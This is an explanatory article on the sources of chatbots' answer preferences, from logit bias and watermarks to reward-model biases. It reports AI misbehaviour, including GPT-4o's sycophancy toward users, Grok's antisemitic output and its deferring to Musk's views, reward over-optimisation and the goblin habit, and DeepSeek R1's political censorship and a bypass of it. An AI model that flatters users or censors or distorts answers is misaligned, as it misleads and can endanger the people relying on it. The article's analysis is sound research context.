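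The model with extra blank tokens also had more computation per answer, but it was not trained to match those tokens to future ones. It scored lower, which suggests that the lookahead itself helps, at least in puzzles where an early mistake rules out a correct solution, although the gain in mazes was small. The method has no built-in preference for any kind of answer, because its hidden steps learn to predict whatever came next in the training data.

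## Components outside the network that reweight, filter or select answers

Preference training and lookahead training both change the network's parameters. A chatbot also runs on separate software written by developers, some of which raises or lowers the chance of particular answers. An effect comes from the parameters if it would remain when someone ran them alone, with plain sampling and only the user's question as input. For example, a trained habit of refusing certain requests would remain, but the effect of a list of banned words would disappear.

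Anyone can run this test on an open model, but only the company can run it on a closed one. Outsiders studying a closed model have to rely on documentation and on experiments with the whole product.

### Adding to the logits

The component closest to what people imagine as a weighting layer is logit bias. A developer supplies a list of tokens with a number for each, and the software adds each number to that token's logit before it samples, as *Class CompletionCreateParams.LogitBias*, a page of documentation for an OpenAI programming library, describes. Adding *b* to a logit multiplies the token's odds by *e* to the power of *b*. For a token that starts with a probability of 0.001, the effect is:

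| Bias | Odds multiplied by | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 148 | 12.9% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 95.7% |

On its help page, OpenAI gives the example of a recipe site that wants the word "microwave" to appear. A bias of 1 often failed to produce the word, and 10 produced it too often, so OpenAI settled on 5. Bias values can range from −100, which in most cases blocks a token, to 100, which makes it practically the only choice.

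The bias applies to tokens, not meanings. To keep "time" out of a continuation of "Once upon a", OpenAI had to ban two tokens, one with a space in front and one without. If "pot" is banned, a recipe may still call for a saucepan. The bonus for "microwave" applies in every sentence, whether or not the word fits, whereas the effects of tuning depend on the context.

Repetition penalties change the logits according to what the text already contains. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, documents a frequency penalty, which grows each time a token recurs, and a presence penalty, which depends only on whether the token has appeared. Developers can set both between −2 and 2. The usual formula is

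new logit = logit − frequency penalty × number of earlier uses − presence penalty (if the token has appeared)

If a token has appeared three times and the frequency penalty is 0.5, its logit falls by 1.5 and its odds fall to 22% of what they were. The penalty counteracts the repetitive loops that greedy decoding tends to produce. A negative penalty encourages repetition.

Developers can also force the output into a format. OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* describes how a developer can supply a grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings are valid, so that GPT-5 can write only strings the grammar accepts. Software usually enforces such rules by giving every token that would break them a probability of zero and rescaling the other probabilities.

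A forced format can make a model appear to have a preference. Suppose a model answers a disputed question with "It depends" 97% of the time, "yes" 2% and "no" 1%. If the format allows only "yes" or "no", the probabilities become 67% and 33%. A survey using this format would then report a two-to-one preference for "yes" in a model that almost always avoids the choice.

### Watermarks

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words that software can detect later. Google DeepMind's version, SynthID-Text, replaces the ordinary random draw of the next token. The software feeds the last few tokens and a secret key into a hash function, a fixed rule whose output looks random, and uses the result to assign every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1. It then draws pairs of candidates from the next-token distribution and keeps the one with the higher number from each pair, or picks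 at random if they tie. It pairs the winners and repeats the comparison in further layers, with new numbers for each layer.

In the three-token vocabulary, B starts with a probability of 0.245. With one layer, if B's number is 1 and the others have 0, B wins whenever the software draws it at least once, and its chance rises to 0.43. If B has 0 and the others have 1, B wins only when both candidates are B, and its chance falls to 0.06. B's chance averaged over all the ways to assign the numbers is still 0.245. Someone with the key can recompute the numbers for a suspect text and check whether its tokens have a 1 more often than expected by chance.

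*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* reports a live test in Google's chatbot, Gemini. Google sent a random fraction of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark, then analysed about 20 million responses. Users gave a thumbs-up 0.01% more often and a thumbs-down 0.02% less often with the watermark, and neither difference was statistically significant. Raters also found no significant difference when they compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions, all generated by Gemma 7B, a small open model. Google then put the watermark into regular use in Gemini.

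Ratings can show that answers are worse, but not that they are merely different. A better reason to expect the watermark not to favour any opinion is that its numbers come from a hash and don't depend on what the tokens mean. The watermark does make different responses to the same prompt somewhat less varied. A stronger version, with more than two candidates in each match, is easier to detect but also shifts the average probabilities and lowers quality. Paraphrasing weakens the watermark, and greedy decoding makes it impossible because both candidates would always be the same token.

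Google has released SynthID Text as open source, so other developers can add it to their models. More may soon do so in Europe, where transparency duties apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announces a voluntary code to help companies meet these duties. The code covers machine-readable marks in text where technically feasible, according to Digital Watch's *EU publishes the final Code for labelling AI-generated content*.

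### A second model that supplies some of the words

A second network can also choose some of the words while the first one writes. In *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024), a large base model writes as long as its top token has a probability above a threshold, set at 0.3 or 0.4 in the main tests. When the probability drops below that, a small tuned model supplies the next word, and then the base model continues.

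The method works because a base model's top token tends to have a low probability at the positions where tuning would change the answer. In one comparison, the base model's top probability was below 0.5 at only 11% of positions, but these included more than 80% of the positions where the tuned model's choice was outside the base model's top three.

In one example, 39 girls and 4 boys try out for a basketball team and 26 of them get called back. Asked how many didn't make the cut, the base model Llama-2-70b immediately answered 21. When the small model supplied openings such as "Sure, I'd" and "So, let's", it worked through the steps and correctly answered 17. The table gives average accuracy on 11 sets of questions.

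| Large base model | Base model alone | Small tuned model alone | Both, with Nudging | Large tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70b | 33.8% | 42.5% | 57.9% | 56.7% |
| Gemma-2-27b | 12.4% | 55.7% | 70.3% | 74.4% |
| OLMo-7b | 28.9% | 31.3% | 40.8% | 39.2% |

About 10% of the words came from the small model. The first column probably understates the base models' knowledge, because Gemma-2-27b can hardly contain less knowledge than a much smaller model. It more likely failed to process the text as a question.

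An older method, proxy tuning, changes the whole distribution at every step:

new logit = large base model's logit + (small tuned model's logit − small base model's logit)

The bracketed term measures how much tuning changed the small model's score for that token. It is related to the implicit reward in DPO, but it is computed for each token from one model and added to another model's score. On a smaller test with three base models, proxy tuning scored 53.2%, 61.2% and 36.3%, while Nudging scored 58.0%, 70.9% and 42.0%. Nudging also ran about 19 times as fast in a simple implementation.

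Later work suggests that Nudging would miss some of the changes that reasoning training makes. Nudging intervenes only when the model is uncertain, but in *Sparse but Critical*, training with DAPO sometimes reversed confident choices. Fei and colleagues leave open whether Nudging could guide reasoning strategies such as backtracking.

Many commercial systems run a small model beside a large one, usually for speed. In speculative sampling, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. The standard acceptance rule preserves the large model's probabilities, so the small model does not change how likely each answer is.

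### Choosing the best of several answers

In best-of-*n* selection, the model writes *n* complete answers, a separate reward model scores them, and the software returns the one with the highest score. If a share *q* of the model's answers is excellent, the chance that at least one of the *n* answers is excellent is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*, as in pass@k.

In the earlier example, answers A, B and C had probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and scores of 0, 1 and 2. The software returns A only if all *n* drafts are A, which has a probability of 0.70^*n*. It returns C if at least one draft is C, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95^*n*. The last row of the table assumes, as before, that the reward model is wrong about C, whose true value is −1.

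| | *n* = 1 | *n* = 2 | *n* = 4 | *n* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.003 |
| Probability of B | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Probability of C | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Average score | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 1.56 |
| Average true value | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.39 | −0.12 |

So over-optimisation doesn't require any training. A moderate *n* improves the answers, but with a large *n*, the selected answers are mostly ones the reward model has mistakenly scored too highly. Unlike training with a KL-penalised reward, best-of-*n* uses only the order of the scores, so the probabilities in the table would be the same if C's score were 200 instead of 2.

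Microsoft's reference also lists a setting called best_of, which sounds similar but uses no reward model. The server generates several completions and returns the one with the highest log-probability per token. Averaging per token removes the advantage short texts have in total probability. The setting favours answers to which the network already assigns high probability, so it works more like a decoding rule than a preference.

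### Filters, routers and fallbacks

A safety classifier is usually a separate model that reads the user's message, the answer or both and estimates whether the content breaks a rule. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software blocks the answer or replaces it. The network's probabilities don't change, but users see a different mix of answers. If a filter blocks C in the example and shows a fixed refusal instead, 5% of users get the refusal and the shares of A and B stay the same. If the software draws again whenever it gets C, A's share rises to 0.74 and B's to 0.26.

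A router selects which model gets a request, perhaps based on the request's difficulty. A fallback sends the request to another model when the first is unavailable or a classifier has flagged a problem. Google's watermark test used a simple random router. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user assumes that ChatGPT sometimes sends requests to a model that doesn't reason before answering, but a forum comment is weak evidence of how the product works.

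Routing requests to different models can mislead anyone measuring a chatbot's leanings, because the result may not describe any one model. For example, if 80% of requests go to a model that answers "yes" 90% of the time and 20% go to a model that answers "yes" 30% of the time, a tester would see "yes" 78% of the time.

### System prompts and the Grok incidents

Developers can also change the network's input instead of adjusting its output probabilities directly. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's messages, as TechYes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* explains. Pages from a web search and stored notes about the user (often called memory) are added to the input in the same way. The network computes different probabilities because it is continuing a longer text, and developers add nothing to the logits afterwards.

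In February 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, briefly left out unflattering mentions of Musk and Donald Trump. An xAI engineering lead blamed an employee who had instructed the chatbot to ignore sources that said either man spread misinformation, according to Aggregoctt's *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*.

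The Decoder (2025) reports that someone changed the prompt again on 14 May, and Grok began to bring up alleged violence against white people in South Africa. xAI said in a statement, which VentureBeat reproduces, that an unauthorised change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its system prompts from then on.

The worst incident came in July, when Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update to other code had accidentally put old instructions back into Grok's input, where they stayed for 16 hours. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes the company as calling the cause "independent of the underlying language model".

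xAI supported this with ablations, experiments that remove or change one part at a time to see which part matters. They pointed to three passages, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) copied from the company's account. One told Grok not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". Another asked it to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the last to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging. None of them mentions Hitler or Jews. Grok was answering posts on X, some of them extremist, and the instructions apparently led it to continue in the same spirit.

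Musk, however, wrote on 12 July that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem by changing the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative (2025). The two accounts are compatible. The old instructions set off the behaviour, but the effect of any instruction depends on the model's parameters, and the same three passages might have had much less effect on another model. Only xAI could run the ablations on the system as it was that day, so outsiders cannot verify its account of the trigger.

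The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that the newspaper put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through xAI's developer interface, each time with a system prompt that xAI had used at some point. By 11 July, the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, mainly on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mainly on social issues (FlowingData, 2025). Unprompted Grok, a separate version for businesses, gave more neutral answers. Before this test, Fortune (2025) had quoted an expert who linked a shift to the right in early July to a change in the prompt.

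Testing through the developer interface is close to running the parameters alone, though other software behind the interface may have affected the answers. The results suggest that much of the political lean came from the prompts. A prompt written to push answers one way moved a third of them the other way, which would be odd for a component that directly controlled political direction.

Another problem, with the new Grok 4, involved both the model and its search tool. When asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own but that xAI had made it, and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said, according to an xAI statement recorded by Willison. The published system prompt didn't instruct it to do this, The Decoder notes, and a question about the best type of mango didn't lead to such a search. The model needed the search tool to fetch Musk's posts, and the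 tool looked them up only because the model requested it. xAI responded by changing the prompt.

### Advertising and ChatGPT's answers

Advertising gives a company a motive to favour some answers. OpenAI (2026) began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February and later announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It says that ChatGPT's answers "remain independent and unbiased" and that conversations stay private. AINews reports that the ads are labelled and appear separately from the answers.

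LLMBase reports that OpenAI's system chooses ads using the topic of the conversation, past chats and stored preferences. OpenAI promises that nothing from the advertisers enters the answer.

Outsiders have checked the ads in ChatGPT more than the answers. LLMBase reports that WIRED asked ChatGPT 500 questions to track the ad rollout, but counting ads can't show whether the answers would have been different without them. Fastline Marketing Group's *Understanding the difference between a policy commitment and a technical guarantee* says that no public audit or third-party review exists. A marketing firm is not a strong authority on that, though OpenAI's statement doesn't cite an audit either.

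To test this properly, researchers would ask the same questions from many accounts, with ads switched on for a random half of them, and count how often the answers recommend an advertiser's product. They would need about 6,500 answers in each group to reliably detect that a brand appears in 22% of answers instead of 20%. The test would miss any favouritism that applied equally to both groups, so finding no difference would support OpenAI's claim about the ad system but would not rule out a commercial bias that reached the model in some other way.

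### What is documented about closed products

| Component | What companies document | What outsiders don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Logit bias, repetition penalties, forced formats | OpenAI and Microsoft describe them as settings for developers | Whether companies apply hidden values of their own in chat products |
| Watermarks | Google reports that it watermarks text in the Gemini app | The key, and whether text from Google's developer interface carries the mark |
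| Guided decoding | Researchers have published methods that work on open models | Whether any major chatbot uses it to shape answers |
| Best-of-*n* with a reward model | The method is public; Microsoft's best_of ranks by probability | Whether a given chatbot reply was one of several drafts |
| Classifiers, routers, fallbacks | Companies describe some of them in general terms | Thresholds, routing rules, and which model wrote a given reply |
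| System prompts | xAI publishes Grok's, and Anthropic publishes Claude's | Whether the published text is all that the network receives |
| Advertising | OpenAI states that ads do not influence answers | Whether an independent test would confirm it |

Users can infer some of the unknowns from a chatbot's behaviour. If it deletes a half-written answer and shows a standard notice, a filter has almost certainly acted, because the network can only add tokens. A sudden change of style or speed suggests that another model has taken over. But a component that adds a small, steady bias would leave no visible trace in a single reply.

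A company can also remove users' access to a setting while keeping the mechanism behind it. In July 2025, Microsoft listed logit bias, both repetition penalties, temperature and the option to see token probabilities among the parameters that OpenAI's reasoning models did not support. Developers therefore lost a way to add their own weighting and, without token probabilities, a way to look for weighting that someone else had added.

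Even a company that publishes its prompts can be mistaken about which instructions its model receives. TechYes found in May 2025 that xAI and Anthropic were among the few major companies to publish theirs. Less than two months later, the July update gave Grok old instructions that xAI had not meant to use.

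## Why models favour some answers, and how to find the cause

When a chatbot keeps giving the same answer, the cause may lie in the text it first learned from, in its later training or in the software around it. The cause is rarely clear from the answer alone. Researchers and companies have traced several such habits to a particular stage, though not always the same one.

### "Love" and "Freedom"

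A reward model, the second network that scores answers during preference training, is supposed to represent what people like. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested ten leading open reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and the others on Meta's Llama. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, some of the same researchers had compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same human comparisons. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while the Llama-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom".

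To check whether this was just one odd pair, the researchers used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They compared the scores of 263 words that experts had sorted into two groups. Agency words, such as "success" and "freedom", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "family", concern relationships. For the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, which would not have happened if a model gave "love" a high score in every context.

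The effect sizes, measured as Cohen's *d*, were 0.40 to 0.43. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group. For two bell curves 0.4 apart, a random value from the higher one is greater than a random value from the lower one about 61% of the time. The two favourite words therefore make the contrast look sharper than it is. Among the ten top-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models also had more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33.

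### Tracing the split to pretraining

Reward models usually start as copies of language models, so Christian and colleagues next examined the language models themselves. They ranked 82 of the nouns by the probability that the tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to each as an answer, and found the same split. The versions that had only been pretrained also showed it, so it existed before any preference training.

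They then treated the difference between two language models as an implicit reward, based on the ratio of their probabilities. The plain ratio is misleading for rare tokens. If Gemma gives a token one chance in a billion and Llama gives it one in a million, the ratio is a thousand, although neither model would ever write it. The researchers therefore weighted the ratio by the average probability:

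score(*v*) = ½ × (P_Gemma(*v*) + P_Llama(*v*)) × log(P_Llama(*v*) / P_Gemma(*v*))

For the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" had the highest score of all tokens (0.50), and "Love" had the lowest (−0.39) apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of tuned models from the two families. The models ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size.

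To see how long the inherited differences last, they trained new reward models on both families with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 human comparisons, the gap narrowed during about the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset, more data reduced the gap. Mitigating the difference between Gemma and Llama took roughly 100,000 comparisons, which still did not close the gap between either family and reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen. Another team's reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, but that team's training method is designed to preserve the starting model's ability to write text, which may also preserve its leanings.

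A lean of this kind can enter preference training twice. In the formula for the ideal tuned model, P₀ × exp(r/β), the starting model supplies P₀ and the reward model supplies *r*. If both models come from the same family, they may lean the same way. Suppose the starting model gives "Love" a probability of 0.6 and "Freedom" 0.4, and the reward model scores "Love" higher by 0.5. At β = 0.5, the odds in favour of "Love" rise from 1.5 to 4.1. The KL penalty does not correct the starting model's lean, because it keeps the tuned model close to the starting model.

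The experiments trace the split to pretraining, but not to particular documents. They also rely on one-word answers, although the earlier work found similar patterns in answers a few tokens longer.

### A taste for familiar text

Human comparisons can add a lean of their own. Typicality bias is the tendency of annotators to prefer text that feels familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that it is a basic cause of mode collapse, the narrowing of a model's output to a few answers. They describe the reward as

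reward = true quality + α × log P₀(answer)

where P₀, the base model's probability, stands in for familiarity. If α is above zero, people give the more familiar of two equally good answers a higher reward.

To measure α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and found that the more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base as the measure of familiarity and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, give or take 0.07 in both cases. However, equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A more probable answer might also be clearer, so some of the measured bias could be a reasonable preference for clarity.

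Putting this reward into the formula for the ideal tuned model gives

P(*y*) = P₀(*y*)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality of *y* / β) / Z

Among equally good answers, the quality term is the same and drops out. What remains is the starting probability raised to a power above 1, which has the same effect on those answers as a lower temperature. Take three equally funny jokes with starting probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and let α be 0.6. At β = 0.6, the exponent is 2 and the first joke's share rises to 66%. At β = 0.2, the exponent is 4 and its share is 87%, while the third joke falls to 2%. With α at zero, all three would keep their original shares. (The real size of the effect depends on the scale of the rewards, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.)

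Under this explanation, the bias can arise even when the reward model and the algorithm have no faults, because a reward model that reproduced the annotators' judgements perfectly would reproduce the bias too.

A different prompt can bring back much of the lost variety. If a model almost always tells the same coffee joke, asking for five jokes with their probabilities makes it write a list, and a typical list contains different jokes. In *Verbalized Sampling*, this method made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did, and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity.

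*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) finds the same mismatch in a stricter setting, where the model should choose evenly among several options. More than 94% of calls produced the same option. In some cases the favourite's logit was more than 14 above the alternative's, giving it odds of over a million to one. At a temperature of 2, the odds would still be about 1,100 to one.

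### Why so many stories have a lighthouse

Typicality bias makes a model's common answers more common, so this bias does not easily explain a favourite that was rare to begin with. Hamilton and Mimno (2026) report such a case in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*. They gave four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, five short prompts asking for a story, and ran each prompt 1,000 times per model. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% and the name "Elias" in 26.5%.

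"Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in these stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels, and it was also rare in web fiction. The training data for the Allen Institute's OLMo 3 is public, so the researchers could search it for the source. They found 78,958 stories in the post-training data, but only 3,053 of them contained any of the 11 words.

| Post-training stage | Stories | Share containing one of the 11 words |
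|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

The share is higher in the later stages but still far below 88%, so something must have amplified these stories. Hamilton and Mimno speculate, without having tested it, that alignment training steers models away from the copyrighted characters and adult content common in the post-training stories, which leaves the lighthouse keeper as a safe choice.

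The word count for the DPO data covered only the preferred answer in each pair. DPO trains a model on the difference between the preferred and rejected answers, so if "Elias" were just as common in the rejected ones, its frequency in the preferred ones would explain little. An obvious next step would be to compare how often the name appears in each. Retraining OLMo 3 without the 3,053 stories would be a better test, but an expensive one.

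### Repetition in poems and names

Poems have the same problem on a larger scale. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) generated 1.13 million poems with 16 tuned open models, across 15 poetic forms and 248 subjects. They used other models to write the requests so that no single wording could bias the result. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems.

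Other habits were specific to one model family. Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26 to 53% of their poems, and no other model used it in more than 2%. Mistral's Ministral models opened 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush". A habit confined to one family probably comes from that family's data or training method, since all of these models generate text in the same basic way.

The models could rhyme thousands of different words but used a few of them far more often than the rest. The most frequent 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31 to 50% of all uses, compared with 12% in a collection of published human poems. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the human collection has only 1,442 poems, while each model wrote about 70,000. A larger collection contains many more rare pairs, so its top 1% includes more pairs. Matthews and Hamilton tested no base models, so they couldn't determine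 which stage of training narrowed the vocabulary.

In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) measured repetition as the chance that two randomly chosen characters have the same name. Across 20 models and four languages, the average was 7.3%, about what you would get by drawing at random from 14 equally common names. When the researchers banned the usual names, the models repeated other names instead, and the share of names found among real people fell by more than half. A ban removes the most likely names but does not spread the probability evenly over the rest.

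Their own method works better because it keeps count. The model writes a story with placeholders and then proposes five sets of names, each with a stated probability *p*. A program picks a set with a chance proportional to

*p* × exp(−λ × *s*)

where *s* measures how often the names have already come up and λ sets how strongly that counts. This brought the chance of a shared name down to 0.4%. The formula has the same form as the one for the ideal tuned model, but here a separate program really does apply the weighting, and anyone can switch it off.

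### Models that are too varied

Tuned models do not always repeat themselves too much. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compare a model with the people it is meant to imitate by asking how often two answers to the same question coincide:

collision probability = sum of P(answer)² over all answers

collision ratio = model's collision probability / people's collision probability

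A ratio above 1 means the model repeats itself too much, and one below 1 means its answers are too varied. If people give three answers with shares of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, two people chosen at random agree 51% of the time. A model with shares of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 then has a ratio of 1.6, while one that gives each answer a third of the time has a ratio of 0.65.

The researchers took four small tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families and fine-tuned them on answers to three large social surveys. Before this training, three of the four had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With enough survey data, all four models had median ratios close to 1. The researchers also used a collection of human solutions to programming problems, for which they measured similarity in structure instead of exact matches. The models' ratios there started between 0.74 and 1.64 and moved towards 1 from above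 and below.

With limited data, a model can repeat answers too often or too rarely. Skobelev and colleagues prove that a trained model's average collision probability equals the correct value plus three terms. The first is the variation between training runs and the second is the square of the average error, and both can only increase repetition. The third can be negative, depending on whether the average error falls on answers that are common among people. A model that begins with nearly even probabilities and sees few examples may therefore remain too varied.

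These results concern supervised fine-tuning on answers from the people the model should imitate. More data cannot remove typicality bias from preference training in the same way. If annotators favour familiar text, a larger set of comparisons will contain the same bias and only allow a more precise estimate of it.

### The flattering GPT-4o

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is wrong or unwise. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2022 that RLHF made models more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer. In 2023, Anthropic researchers found that human raters and reward models sometimes rated a convincingly written sycophantic answer above a truthful one.

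The best-known case began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised trivial messages extravagantly and supported reckless decisions. In one widely shared example, the chatbot congratulated someone who said they had stopped taking prescribed psychiatric medication. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and reinforced negative emotions.

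OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals and gives each a weight. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Its other changes included attempts to make better use of memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

A hypothetical calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the primary signal and 2 points higher on user ratings. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, its total reward is 0.7 lower than the honest answer's. If the developers change the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 and the scores stay the same, its total reward is 0.2 higher. At β = 0.5, the first set of weights cuts the odds of the flattering answer over the honest one to about a quarter of their starting value,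 and the second raises them by about half.

OpenAI's tests before the launch missed the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users liked the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and launched it anyway. A trial that measures whether users like the answers can hardly detect flattery, because users often like flattery at first.

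Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which could be done quickly, to reduce the worst effects. But the leaning was in the model's parameters, so on Monday OpenAI began replacing the model with the earlier version of GPT-4o. The replacement took about 24 hours.

This explanation of the cause is still OpenAI's own. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its shorter first statement, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In the later account, OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says each change may have played a part. The account reports no experiment that removed one change at a time, so it is unknown how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

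Companies have since reported progress on newer models, based on their own measurements. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70 to 85% lower than its predecessor on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions, and Google DeepMind said that Gemini 3 was less sycophantic than earlier versions. The problem has not disappeared. Users found OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, oddly overfamiliar.

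### How a reward spread goblins

The complaints about GPT-5.1 led OpenAI to a stranger habit, which it traced more closely. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. By GPT-5.4, the increase was most obvious among users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality. This personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of goblins, which works out at about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

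The Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language, which could have explained the difference. But OpenAI had also trained its models with a reward designed to encourage that personality. OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward tended to score answers with either word higher.

OpenAI then measured how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, although the reward applied only with the prompt. OpenAI concludes that the habit had spread from answers given with the prompt to answers given without it. Some of the models' answers also went back into supervised fine-tuning, which could reinforce the habit.

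OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its programming assistant, to suppress mentions of goblins. The company had accidentally trained the habit into the model and then partly masked it, so someone who removed the instruction and saw more goblins might wrongly conclude that the prompt had been neutral and the model was showing its true character.

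### Censorship in DeepSeek's R1

Political censorship is a good test of whether a model favours some answers because of its parameters or because of the software around them. DeepSeek offers its reasoning model R1 in its own app, but has also published the model's parameters. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), filters on the company's servers monitor prompts and answers in the app and interrupt or overwrite text on sensitive subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests.

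Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) report in *R1dacted* that R1 still censors its answers when someone runs it on their own computer, so the filters don't do all the censoring. To study this political censorship, they had to separate it from ordinary safety refusals. An existing set of 1,156 prompts about sensitive Chinese topics was of little use, because OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of the prompts, many of which asked for something harmful.

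The researchers therefore built a new set of questions. They took topics from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet, and gathered questions from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They discarded every question that any of three other models flagged as unsafe, then kept only those that R1 censored, which left about 10,030. R1 answered 97.3% of these with a standard statement favourable to China and openly refused the other 2.7%. In both cases, it skipped the reasoning it normally writes first.

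The skipped reasoning suggests a learned response to certain subjects. A special prompting method got around the censorship in about 97.9% of the samples, so the information is often still in the parameters. *Six misconceptions about large language models* notes that independent groups have also changed R1's political behaviour without retraining it from scratch.

The 10,030 prompts are not a random sample, so they don't show how often R1 censors political questions in general. They also can't show how much censorship the app's filter adds, because R1 censors all of them without it. To measure that, researchers would need to take prompts that R1 answers when run locally and count how many of those answers disappear in the app. No such count seems to have been published. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) informally observed that the behaviour of DeepSeek's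 chatbot appeared to be reproducible through its developer interface. This suggests that the filter may sometimes add little, but the test used a different model, DeepSeek-V3, and the interface may have filters too.

### How to find the cause of a leaning

These cases suggest a procedure anyone can follow for an open model. Suppose a chatbot answers "Love" whenever someone asks it to name the greatest thing ever in one word.

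The first step is to ask the same question many times, in a new chat each time and with memory switched off. Even if 20 attempts all give the same answer, another answer could have a probability of 14%, since it would still have about a 5% chance of not appearing. With 300 attempts, an answer with a probability of 1% would have about the same chance of being missed. Plain sampling is preferable where possible, because other decoding settings can exaggerate a slight lead.

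The tester should next vary the wording. If the question offers a choice, the tester should reverse the order of the options. If the model picks the first option both times, it favours a position rather than an answer. It also helps to ask for the worst thing, as Christian and colleagues did, because the model's preference should reverse if it reflects a value but not if the model just favours a word. If small changes in phrasing produce different answers, the model may have no general preference to explain.

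The third step is to remove the system prompt, along with search results and stored notes about the user. If "Love" then becomes much less common, the prompt was contributing. If nothing changes, the current prompt is probably not the cause, but training under an earlier prompt may be, as with the goblins.

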